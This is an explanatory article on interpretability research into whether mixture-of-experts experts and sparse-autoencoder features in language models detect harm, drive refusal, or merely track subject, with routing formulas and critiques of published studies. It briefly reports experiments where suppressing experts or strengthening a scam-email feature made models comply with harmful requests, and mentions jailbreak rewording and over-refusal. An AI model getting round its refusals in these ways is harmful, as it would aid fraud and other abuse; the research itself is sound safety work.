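# Safety components or topic detectors: how to tell what a specialised part of a language model does

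## Why a component that responds to harmful requests may only be recognising their subject

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network behaves by examining its internal parts. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they often look for the parts that make a model safe, meaning those that register a request as dangerous or lead the model to decline it. A component here is any part of a model that researchers can examine separately. Most of the work concerns two kinds of component, the experts that designers build into some models and the features that researchers extract from a model's activity with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

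To find safety components, researchers usually run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then pick out the components that are more active on the harmful set. Suppose many of the harmful requests ask for help with fraud, such as forged invoices or messages that imitate a bank, while the harmless ones are mostly about recipes and travel plans. If one expert processes a much larger share of the harmful text than of the harmless text, the researchers might label it a safety expert. But an expert that handles text about money would produce the same result, and it would be just as active if somebody asked how a savings account works. Because the two sets differ in subject as well as harmfulness, the comparison cannot distinguish a safety expert from a finance expert.

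Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, ran the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. For each expert, Siddiky computed its share of the routing in its layer and subtracted the average share on benign prompts from the average on harmful ones. An expert was called "malicious-dominant" if the difference reached 0.05 and the expert was used enough to matter. The rule does not account for what the prompts are about. With ten prompts in a group, two harmful prompts on one subject that each raised an expert's share by 0.25 would be enough to reach the threshold. Siddiky describes the rule as a heuristic filter and found that most experts served both groups about equally, so the paper does not rely heavily on the label, but readers could easily adopt it.

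### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes a token

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Mixtral has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 entries. In the first layers, the hidden state reflects little more than the token itself. It reflects more context in later layers because each layer has an attention step that mixes in information from earlier tokens.

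After attention, an ordinary layer sends every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many such networks side by side in each layer, the experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token. Developers like the design because the model can hold a great many parameters while the cost of processing a token stays low. A router, which is a small linear map, decides which experts a token goes to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the standard form. Write *h* for the token's hidden state as it enters this step and *P* for the router, a matrix with one row per expert. The router computes

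$$g = P h$$

which gives one score per expert. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores (two out of eight in Mixtral) and ignores the rest. Call the chosen set *S*. The layer then converts the scores into positive weights $s_e$, runs the chosen experts, and adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \text{FFN}_e(h)$$

Here $\text{FFN}_e$ is the network of expert *e*. The layer adds this sum to the token's running hidden state and passes the result to the next layer.

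Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has four experts, *k* = 2, and a hidden state of only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1). The router's four rows are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each row by *h* gives the scores 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, so the token goes to experts 1 and 2, and experts 3 and 4 don't run. Mixtral computes its weights from those two experts' scores alone, by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total. That gives 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 2. If expert 1 returns (1, 3) and expert 2 returns (2, −1), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (2, −1), or about (1.27, 1.92).

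Suppose that the first number in *h* is high when the text is about money, and that the token above came from a request for help with fraud. A token from an innocent question about banking might have the hidden state (2, 0.8). Its scores are 2, 0.8, 0.6 and −1.2, so the router sends it to the same two experts as the fraud token, with nearly the same weights, 0.77 and 0.23. This happens because the router is linear. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much two tokens' scores can differ, based on the distance between their hidden states, and they confirmed on five pre-trained models that tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. If a model represents fraud requests and other financial text similarly, the router will send both to mostly the same experts, whatever those experts do.

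The same measurements showed that tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores too. So even if one expert handles both fraud requests and weapons requests, the model may not represent the two as similar, let alone represent both as harmful.

An expert could still respond to harm itself, because the hidden state carries context, and harmful intent is part of that context. Wang and colleagues compared the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the first layer, the word went largely to the same experts in both settings, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A router in a later layer could in principle separate two requests that share nearly all their words and differ only in what the user wants. Whether a given router does this has to be tested, and researchers still disagree about how far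 experts specialise by subject.

### What a sparse autoencoder finds

Designers build experts into a model as distinct units, but the model's concepts are not divided up this way. A model represents more concepts than its hidden state has entries, so the concepts overlap, and a single entry typically helps represent many unrelated ones. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to untangle them.

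It has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the vector *x* of a model's activations at some point and computes an activity for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each feature, plus a constant *b*:

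$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing it to represent each token with only a few active features out of a very large number. An SAE feature is a direction in the model's activations, together with a number for how strongly a given token's activations point in that direction.

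In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. Many features were easy to interpret. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

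Training an SAE produces directions without names. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Because this description only summarises when the feature is active, it is ambiguous in the same way as the expert's label. If the top passages for a feature are all scam emails, the feature may stand for deception or for urgent messages about money. The features may also miss parts of a safety mechanism. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, and those parts could be in the remainder.

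### Refusal and the steps that may lead to it

Refusal is a behaviour that developers train into a model. A model fresh from its first phase of training has learned to continue text, and has little reason to turn a request down. Later rounds of training teach it to answer most requests and decline some. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the purpose is to let a model decline inappropriate or unsupported requests selectively, and the refusals that result have a recognisable tone and structure. This makes them fairly easy to count. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, did what many studies do and searched the replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". (A count of this kind will miss a refusal in unusual words.)

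Training a model to refuse harmful requests shapes its replies but doesn't determine how it arrives at them. The model might work in stages. It would first identify the subject of the request, such as bank transfers, then assess whether the request is harmful, which for a bank transfer may depend on whose money it is, and finally start to produce a refusal. But it could also take a shortcut. If nearly all the requests about some subject in its training were harmful, the subject alone might come to trigger the refusal, without any assessment of harm.

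Some evidence suggests that the last two stages are distinct. Zhao and colleagues found in three open-weight chat models that hidden states at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the very end of the input cluster mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) identified separate sets of SAE features for harm and refusal in two chat models, and found that the harm features causally affect the refusal features. Harmfulness and refusal also don't always coincide in behaviour, since models comply with some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. A question about how to "kill the lights" in a bedroom can test for the second failure because it uses a violent verb without asking about violence.

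### Three roles a component could play

If the stages are real, a component that is more active on harmful prompts could belong to any of them. Each possibility is a different claim that could turn out to be false.

A *topic detector* is a component whose activity depends on the subject of the text, whether or not the request is harmful. To be one, the expert in the fraud example would have to be about as active on harmless financial questions as on fraudulent ones, and much less active on harmful requests about other subjects.

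A *harm detector* is a component whose activity depends on whether a request is harmful, whatever its subject. It would have to separate harmful from harmless requests within each subject, such as finance, medicine or computer security.

A *refusal component* is one whose removal or strengthening changes how often the model refuses requests across different subjects. Because this definition depends on how the component affects the output, regardless of what activates it, recording its activity alone cannot show that it is a refusal component. Researchers have to intervene, most simply by suppression, which means switching the component off while the model runs and seeing what changes.

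| Role | Harmless question about finance | Harmful request about finance | Harmful request about another subject | Refusals under suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic detector (finance) | Active | Active | Inactive | No condition |
| Harm detector | Inactive | Active | Active | No condition |
| Refusal component | No condition | No condition | No condition | Change, across subjects |

*Safety component* is the umbrella term for harm detectors and refusal components. Because of the gaps in the table, a component can be neither a safety component nor a topic detector. A component can also meet two of the definitions, since two of them concern activity and the third concerns effect.

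*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces which early features most influence a model's decision to refuse. When a model refused a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a feature for sexual content. Its description suggests that it represents a subject, but it still contributed to the refusal. It would count as a refusal component only if it also influenced refusals on other subjects, and one prompt can't show whether it does. Perhaps models that refuse because of a prompt's subject do so through features like this one.

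Other components may fall between the definitions. Zhao and colleagues report that the direction separating harmful from harmless instructions varies more across categories of risk than the direction for refusal does. A component could therefore be active only on fraud, and not on honest finance or weapons. Because it tracks harm within a single subject, it would meet neither of the definitions that concern activity, but it could still be useful in a fraud filter.

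Experts are especially likely to do several jobs at once. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped the features from all the experts by meaning. An average expert's 20 features fell into about 11 groups. Chance would have spread them over 16 or 17, so the experts had some coherence but were far from having a single theme. An expert in such a model could handle both financial vocabulary and the opening words of a refusal. Suppressing it would remove both, so a fall in refusals would not show that its response to fraud requests had anything to do with safety.

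A component may play none of the three roles and still stand out in the comparison. Harmful prompt sets tend to consist of blunt commands, so a component that responds to commands will respond strongly to them. Siddiky notes that Mixtral's developers found its routing often followed syntax more closely than subject, so this may be true of the Mixtral experts labelled "malicious-dominant".

The opposite error is to overlook a component that matters because it is not especially active on harmful text. Siddiky's suppression experiments switched off the five experts in Mixtral that leaned most towards *benign* prompts, and the number of harmful requests the model declined or failed to help with fell from 24 to 14 out of 100. A search for experts that respond to harm would have ranked these five last. The drop is weak evidence, however, because the unmodified model declined 34 out of 100 harmful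 prompts in a parallel experiment, which suggests that its count can differ by ten between experiments even with no experts switched off.

### An early statement of the problem

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that SAEs could work on a production-scale model. The features they found included some for deception, power-seeking, bias and dangerous content, but their introduction warns against reading much into the mere existence of such features. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of many novels, so we should expect a feature that is active on text about lies even in a model that never lies. Harmful requests raise the same difficulty, since a model must represent fraud to explain how banks catch it.

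The team applied the warning to their own findings. When they asked Claude about itself, features for dangerous AI became active. They suggested that the model might be using the concept of harmful AI to explain that its training had made it harmless, but wrote that it remained unclear how the model used these features.

Knowing that a component responds to harmful material may not tell us what it does. Two other features from the same study both respond to such material, but in tests one pushed Claude towards compliance and the other towards refusal. The first was active on scam emails. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, Claude wrote a scam email that it would ordinarily have declined to write. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts would probably have flagged this feature, but calling it a safety component would have got its effect backwards. The second was active on text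 about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Templeton and colleagues estimated that, on a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, it contributed more than any other feature to the word "cannot" in the reply. Each test used a single prompt, so neither shows what the feature does on other prompts.

They also measured the gap between activity and effect directly, using a harmless question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They ranked the features by how active they were on the prompt, and by how much suppressing each one lowered the model's preference for the right answer, Sacramento, over a wrong one. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, so a researcher who examined only the ten most active would have missed seven of the ten that mattered most to the answer. The feature for the Los Angeles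 Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked in the top five by effect but 70th by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and three in ten should not be taken as a general rate.

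## Finding the components that respond most to harmful prompts

Ranking components by how much more active they are on harmful prompts than on harmless ones takes little compute because it leaves the model unchanged. But which components rank highest depends on several choices, and these choices differ between published studies.

### Routing share and the difference score

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, ran five MoE models on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. For each prompt *p*, they counted how many tokens the router in a given layer sent to each expert *e*. Call this count $n_e(p)$. Dividing it by the total for all experts in the layer gives the expert's routing share on that prompt:

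$$a_e(p) = \frac{n_e(p)}{\sum_j n_j(p)}$$

The difference score is the expert's average share over the harmful set *H* minus its average share over the harmless set *B*:

$$D_e = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} a_e(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} a_e(p)$$

Mixtral's routers choose two of eight experts for each token, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 40 selections in each layer. If 10 of them go to one expert, its share on that prompt is 0.25, twice what it would get if the router spread the tokens evenly. If the expert's share averages 0.25 on harmful prompts and 0.15 on harmless ones, its difference score is 0.10.

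Subtracting corrects for experts that are active on all kinds of text. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) works mainly with differences because the raw frequencies contain a lot of noise from routing unrelated to refusal. But even after subtraction, a high score may not mean much. The shares in a layer add up to 1 on every prompt, so the difference scores in a layer add up to 0. Whenever the two prompt sets differ in any way that affects routing, some experts will have positive scores and one of them will top the ranking.

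Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)activation*, a paper that calls its method SteerMoE, used a slightly different score. They divided the number of tokens for which the router chose an expert by the number of tokens in the whole set, and subtracted one set's rate from the other's:

$$\Delta_e = \frac{A_e^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_e^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

Here $A_e$ is the number of tokens sent to expert *e*, and *N* is the total number of tokens. These rates add up to the number of experts chosen per token, so they are larger than routing shares. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a routing share of roughly 0.05 for Mixtral and just over 0.01 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight experts per token. Pooling the tokens also gives long texts more influence. A single 500-token prompt about banking counts as much as 25 prompts of 20 tokens, whereas Siddiky and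 colleagues gave every prompt the same weight.

Fayyaz and colleagues considered using a ratio instead of a difference but decided that ratios are unreliable for rarely used experts. An expert that handles 50 tokens in one set and 1 in the other has a huge ratio, though the gap could easily be noise. A difference avoids this problem but favours frequently used experts. An expert whose rate rises from 30% to 32% will outrank one whose rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though the second rate has increased tenfold. If a model had a rarely used expert that responded only to requests about some unusual danger, this score would probably miss it.

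Counting tokens also treats every chosen expert alike, although the layer may give one of them nearly three times the weight of another, as in the worked example of the last section. Researchers can add up the routing weights instead. Marbut and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token. In OLMoE, an open model whose routers choose eight experts for each token, this ignores seven of every eight selections, and an expert that always came second would have a frequency of zero. I see no single right measure, but an expert's rank is weak evidence if it is high by one measure and low by another.

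### Prompt tokens, last tokens or reply tokens

Siddiky and colleagues counted every token in the prompt. This uses the most data, but many of those tokens are words about the subject, such as "invoice" or "account", so a topic detector can easily score highly. The early tokens also can't reflect a harmful purpose that only becomes clear at the end of the sentence, because each token's hidden state contains information only from that token and earlier ones.

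Counting only the last few tokens avoids some of this. Chat models put each message into a template that typically ends every prompt with the same markers. The words at those markers are identical in both sets, so any difference in routing must come from context. The markers are also close to the start of the model's reply, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there cluster mainly by whether the model goes on to refuse. Marbut and colleagues used the last five tokens of 200 prompts in each set. However, the context still includes the subject of the request, so a topic detector could be active on the markers too. This method also provides much less data, since five neighbouring tokens from one prompt are far from five independent observations.

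Fayyaz and colleagues counted tokens in the reply. They took harmful questions from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers labelled by people for harm, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by a stock refusal and once by the unsafe answer from the dataset. Because the question is the same both times, its subject alone can't account for the difference.

The replies, though, have very little in common. The refusals came from a list of twelve sentences, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", while an unsafe answer about fraud would discuss banks and payments in detail. An expert that handles apologies would therefore look like a "safe" expert, and one that handles financial text would look like an "unsafe" one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 top-ranked safe experts. Fayyaz and colleagues present this as a sign that the experts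 are interpretable, but we'd also expect it if the ranking had mostly found experts for the wording of refusals.

The order in which a model generates text makes the problem worse. It produces each token from its hidden state at the previous token, so it selects "Sorry" while processing the last token of the prompt. When the experts process "Sorry", the refusal has already begun, and their output helps determine the next word. Activity on reply tokens therefore mixes what caused the refusal with what produces the rest of its wording. In this experiment, the researchers supplied both replies, so the refusal did not come from the model at all.

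Another comparison in the same paper suggests how much wording could matter. To find experts that rely on a supplied document, Fayyaz and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the same questions with and without a relevant passage, and counted only the tokens of the question. With identical words, the differences reached about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 between refusals and unsafe answers. The two comparisons concern different behaviours, so wording may not explain the whole gap. A researcher could check by adding apologies from harmless conversations, such as a shop apologising that an item has sold out. If an expert is as active on those as on refusals, it probably responds to the wording.

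Researchers can rank SAE features in the same way, by subtracting each feature's average activity on other replies from its average on the tokens of refusals. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, left out the subtraction. They trained SAEs on small Qwen3 models and looked for refusal features using a single example, a harmful request about hacking followed by a one-sentence refusal. They kept the features that were active on at least five tokens of the refusal and considered how often and how strongly each was active. With no other reply to compare, a feature for polite first-person sentences could pass this filter as easily as a feature for refusal. The refusal also mentioned hacking and computer systems, so features for those topics could pass too. The researchers then chose among the remaining features by their effect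 on the model's behaviour.

### The choice of harmless prompts

A difference score depends as much on the harmless set as on the harmful one. Siddiky and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful instructions, and their harmless prompts from AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset that a different team compiled. If the two sets of prompts also differ in length or style, experts that respond to that difference will score highly. AEGIS2.0 contains harmful prompts as well, and the researchers used 100 of them in a later experiment, so they could have drawn both sets from it.

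Marbut and colleagues used two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, from an earlier study of refusal. According to He and colleagues, who used the same collection, the harmful prompts come from four benchmarks, including AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions for training assistants. Everyday instructions seldom involve hacking or weapons, so the two sets differ in subject almost as much as they could. Comparing them is a good way to find components that respond to *something* about harmful requests, but that something may be the subject rather than the harm. Harmless prompts on the same subjects would be better, though researchers would have to find or write them.

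### What repeated sampling can and cannot remove

A ranking also depends on which prompts happened to be in the set. *SAFEX* (2025) proposes a remedy that adapts a statistical technique called stability selection. The researchers collected harmful requests from several benchmarks, sampling evenly from categories such as fraud and illegal activities. From this pool they drew a number of samples, $X^{(1)}$ to $X^{(K)}$. For each sample, they computed how often each expert was active, over the prompt and the reply together, and listed the *N* most active experts. They kept only the experts that appeared on every list:

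$$E_{\text{top}} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \text{Top-}N\left(X^{(k)}\right)$$

An expert that makes one list by luck is unlikely to make them all. If its chance of appearing on any one list were 1 in 5, and the samples were independent, its chance of appearing on all five would be 1 in 3,125. When the researchers left this step out for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they got a noticeably different set of experts.

Repeated sampling doesn't help if the pool itself is unbalanced. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 harmful requests in a pool are about finance, and that some expert has a routing share of 0.40 on financial text and 0.10 on everything else, harmful or not. Its average share over the pool is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.19. A random sample of 200 requests will contain about 60 on finance, and nearly always between 48 and 72, so the expert's share will be roughly between 0.17 and 0.21 each time. If a share of 0.15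 is enough to make the list, this finance expert will make every list. In general, if a fraction $q_s$ of the pool is about subject *s*, and the expert's share on that subject is $a_{e,s}$, its expected share in every sample is

$$\sum_s q_s \, a_{e,s}$$

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of this number, but it still depends on the mix of subjects. *SAFEX* samples evenly from categories of harm, which keeps any one category from dominating but can't make the subjects of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones.

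*SAFEX* also ranks experts by how active they are on harmful requests, without subtracting their activity on harmless ones. The researchers compiled a list for harmless prompts too, and found that its activity pattern resembled the one for harmful requests. But they used only the lists for harmful requests and for jailbreaks, which are the same requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. From these they sorted the experts into two groups, one for detecting harmful content and one for controlling the response. Some of the experts in these groups may therefore be active on any text.

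### How small the differences are

The five models that Siddiky and colleagues examined don't appear to send harmful requests to a separate set of experts, because many of the experts used most on harmful prompts were also used most on harmless ones. Harmful and harmless prompts shared 4 of their ten most used experts in Mixtral, 6 in DeepSeek-MoE and OLMoE, and 7 in Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

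The researchers also compared the routing as a whole, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions and *M* is their average, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Across the five models, it ranged from 0.0074 to 0.0408. If a layer had only two experts, a divergence of 0.0074 would mean that harmless prompts split 55 to 45 between them and harmful prompts 45 to 55. At 0.0408, the splits would be about 62 to 38 and 38 to 62.

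A low figure for a whole model doesn't rule out a few strongly specialised experts, because the calculation averages equally over all layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, if one expert's share rose from 0.05 on harmless prompts to 0.25 on harmful ones, and the other shares in its layer shrank in proportion, the whole-model figure would rise by only about 0.001. So the figures are evidence against a wholesale change in routing, but weak evidence about any single expert.

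In all five models, fewer experts were enough to cover 90% of the routing on harmful prompts. In OLMoE, for example, the number was lower by about 75 out of 1,024. This might be related to harm, but it might also mean that the AdvBench prompts are more alike than the AEGIS2.0 ones, since similar prompts tend to use the same experts. On individual prompts, the effective number of experts in use per layer (a measure of how evenly the router spreads its tokens) differed by less than 5% on average in every model.

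Siddiky's earlier study of Mixtral, with ten prompts in each group, had similar results. It classed 216 of the 256 experts as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. These numbers depend on the threshold of 0.05, which Siddiky chose after looking at the scores, to pick out a small group of clearly separated experts. With a lower threshold, fewer experts would have counted as shared.

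### Ranking thousands of components

With so few prompts, some of the 40 experts that responded more to one group may have done so by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical expert's share varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.06, for reasons unrelated to harm. The difference between two averages of ten prompts would then have a standard error of 0.06 × √(2/10), or about 0.027. Roughly 6% of the 256 experts, or about 16, would cross the 0.05 threshold by chance in either direction.

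Larger models have many more experts to test. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so if a researcher tested each one at the usual 5% significance level, about 307 would pass even if none responded to harm. An SAE with 65,000 features, the larger size that He and colleagues trained, could yield more than 3,000 false positives. Using more prompts makes the chance differences smaller, but a 5% test will still pass 5% of the components with no real difference. The problem is worst at the top of the ranking, where chance has raised the scores most, and even a component with a real difference will tend to have an inflated score.

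To estimate how high a component could score by chance, researchers can randomly shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels across the prompts, recompute every component's score, and record the highest. They repeat this many times. If a component's real score is no higher than these recorded maxima, chance could explain it.

Researchers should also test the top components on prompts that weren't used in the ranking. If a component scored highly by luck, its score should fall back towards zero on the new prompts. Siddiky and colleagues set aside 100 harmful prompts, but they used them to measure how suppression affected refusals, not to check whether the same experts would lead the ranking again. The source of the new prompts also matters, because prompts from the same benchmark will have much the same mix of subjects, and a finance expert that topped the first ranking will probably top the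 second.

Suppose the expert in the fraud example comes first in its ranking and scores just as highly on held-out prompts. The researchers can then report that, at the tokens they counted, this expert had a larger routing share on their harmful prompts than on their harmless ones, and by how much. They can't yet call it a safety expert, because a finance expert could show the same difference. Marbut and colleagues reason that an expert responsible for much of a model's refusal behaviour should show a large difference in routing between harmful and harmless prompts. Even if that is right, a large difference doesn't establish that an expert is responsible for refusals.

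## Testing whether a component follows subject matter

The obvious alternative explanation for the expert in the fraud example is that it handles text about finance. Researchers can test this without harmful prompts by comparing how often the router sends the expert text on different subjects. Counting is easy, but making sure that the texts differ only in subject is harder. Researchers have also disagreed since 2024 about whether experts divide up text by subject at all.

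### Measuring a preference for a domain

Papers on this question usually speak of *domains*, a loose word that can mean a subject such as medicine, a source such as Wikipedia, or a task such as solving maths problems. Suppose a collection of text has *N* tokens, of which $N_u$ come from domain *u*. The router sends $n_e$ of all the tokens to expert *e*, including $n_{e,u}$ of those from domain *u*. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, the paper that introduced the model of that name, define an expert's domain specialisation as the fraction of the domain's tokens that reach it:

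$$\frac{n_{e,u}}{N_u}$$

The fraction means little until we compare it with the expert's share of all text, because some experts are busy everywhere. Dividing one by the other gives a preference:

$$\frac{n_{e,u}/N_u}{n_e/N} = \frac{n_{e,u}/n_e}{N_u/N}$$

A value of 1 means that the expert receives the domain's tokens at the same rate as any others. The right-hand side, which Lasy and colleagues use, gives the same number by comparing how common the domain is among the expert's tokens with how common it is in the collection.

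Suppose that 20,000 tokens in a collection of a million are about finance, and that an expert processes 125,000 tokens, including 10,000 of the financial ones. It receives half of the financial text but only an eighth of the text overall, so its preference for finance is 4. Only 8% of the tokens it processes are about finance, although most people would call it a finance expert. We can't tell from the preference what the other 92% are.

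Entropy summarises all of an expert's preferences in one number. If $q_u$ is the fraction of the expert's tokens that come from domain *u*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_u q_u \log_2 q_u$$

With 16 domains of equal size, an expert that takes its tokens equally from all of them has an entropy of 4 bits, and one that takes them all from a single domain has an entropy of 0. An expert with fairly high entropy can still have a strong preference for one domain. If it takes 40% of its tokens from finance and 4% from each of the other 15 domains, its entropy is 3.3 bits, although finance is more than six times as common among its tokens as in the collection.

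Researchers also compute the entropy of other distributions. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports it for the vocabulary that each expert processes and for the router's probabilities on a single token, where a low value means the router is decisive. In one model with a standard router, the entropy of these probabilities ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 of its maximum, depending on the layer. When layers differ this much, an average over the whole model could hide a preference in one layer's router.

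### How genre, vocabulary and formatting can pass for subject

Suppose all the financial text in a collection comes from company reports, and the other text comes from novels and web forums. An expert that processes tables of figures would appear to specialise strongly in finance. Testing it on new company reports wouldn't expose the mistake, because they contain tables too. The held-out text should come from other sources, including financial text in a different form and text in the same form on a different subject. The table shows what we'd expect from three experts that would look alike on company reports.

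| Held-out text | Expert for finance | Expert for tables of figures | Expert for financial words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's annual accounts | Active | Active | Active |
| A forum post asking whether to pay for a car all at once | Active | Inactive | Mostly inactive |
| A table of results from a drug trial | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A novel whose characters "share a bond" and "lose interest" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

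Muennighoff and colleagues found that in one layer of OLMoE, code from GitHub and scientific papers from arXiv often went to the same experts. To find out why, they computed the fraction of each word's occurrences that went to each expert, counting only the router's first choice. One of these experts favoured measurement terms such as "GHz" and "sq", which are common in both sources and rare in books. Another expert in the layer, which often received text from books, favoured family words such as "brother" and "daughter".

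One expert in the same layer seems to respond to spam, though it could easily be mistaken for a medical expert. It received over 80% of the occurrences of "pills", "mg" and the ending "icillin", as in penicillin, but also over 80% of "login", "password" and "Essay". This combination resembles spam from online pharmacies and essay-writing services, which is common in text collected from the web. An expert for spam might also respond strongly to a set of harmful prompts if many of them are about fraud.

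How much routing depends on vocabulary seems to vary between models. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict which experts the router would choose, first from the token's identity alone and then from SAE features, which also reflect context. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. In one layer of OLMoE, predictions from the token alone scored 0.56 and those from SAE features scored 0.74. In a layer of gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73, so a list of the words most often routed to an expert would be a poor guide to what it does there.

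### What model developers reported in 2024

The dispute began with *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), the report that introduced Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues looked for experts that specialised in fields such as mathematics, biology or philosophy, using the Pile, a large collection of text that keeps its sources separate. To their surprise, the router spread physics and maths papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers over the eight experts in nearly the same proportions in all three layers they examined. Only a set of computer-generated maths problems differed slightly, and they attributed this to its artificial and narrow language.

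They did see patterns that looked like syntax. The spaces that indent Python code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, the router's first choice was the same for two consecutive tokens 24% to 28% of the time, depending on the source, compared with 12.5% by chance. This is another reason not to count neighbouring tokens as independent observations.

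*OpenMoE* (2024) describes a search for specialisation at several levels in another open model. The experts did not clearly specialise by domain or programming language, though specialisation was clearer for natural languages and maths tasks. The strongest pattern was that particular tokens went to a few fixed experts whatever the context. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to insufficient training, since they found that context does affect the choice of expert in later layers of gpt-oss-20b.

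Muennighoff and colleagues then found large differences between domains in OLMoE. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance, while text from a general web crawl was spread much more evenly. Mixtral's experts, measured in the same way, stayed close to chance on every domain. They suggested that Mixtral's developers had made its experts from copies of a single trained network, which may have left them too similar to specialise, whereas OLMoE's experts started from scratch. However, hidden states in a first layer carry little context, so the expert that received the arXiv tokens is more likely to respond to the notation of scientific papers than to their subject matter.

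The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) suggests that specialisation also depends on how developers balance the load between experts. Routers tend to send most text to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use. If the penalty applies to each document separately, the router has to spread even a medical article about equally across all the experts, which leaves little room for one to specialise in medicine. The report compares two models with 16 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has. One was trained with such a penalty, and the other had its load balanced over whole batches of documents. The second model showed more specialisation on three domains from the Pile.

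These results come from models with different training, so they don't contradict one another. Evidence of domain experts in OLMoE can't establish that an expert in Mixtral or gpt-oss-20b specialises by domain, so researchers have to test the model they are making the claim about.

### Domain experts and driver experts

An expert can process most of the text in a domain without much influencing the model's answers there. In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. *Domain experts* are those the router favours for a domain's text, and *driver experts* are those that, when disturbed, strongly affect the model's output in that domain.

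To find domain experts, they combined how often the router chose an expert with how certain its choice appeared to be. Let $A_e(D)$ be the fraction of inputs in domain *D* that activate the expert, and *p* the weight that the router gives it among the chosen experts. Their score is

$$S_e(D) = \bigl(1 - H_e(D)\bigr)\,A_e(D), \qquad H_e(D) = \text{average of } -p \log p$$

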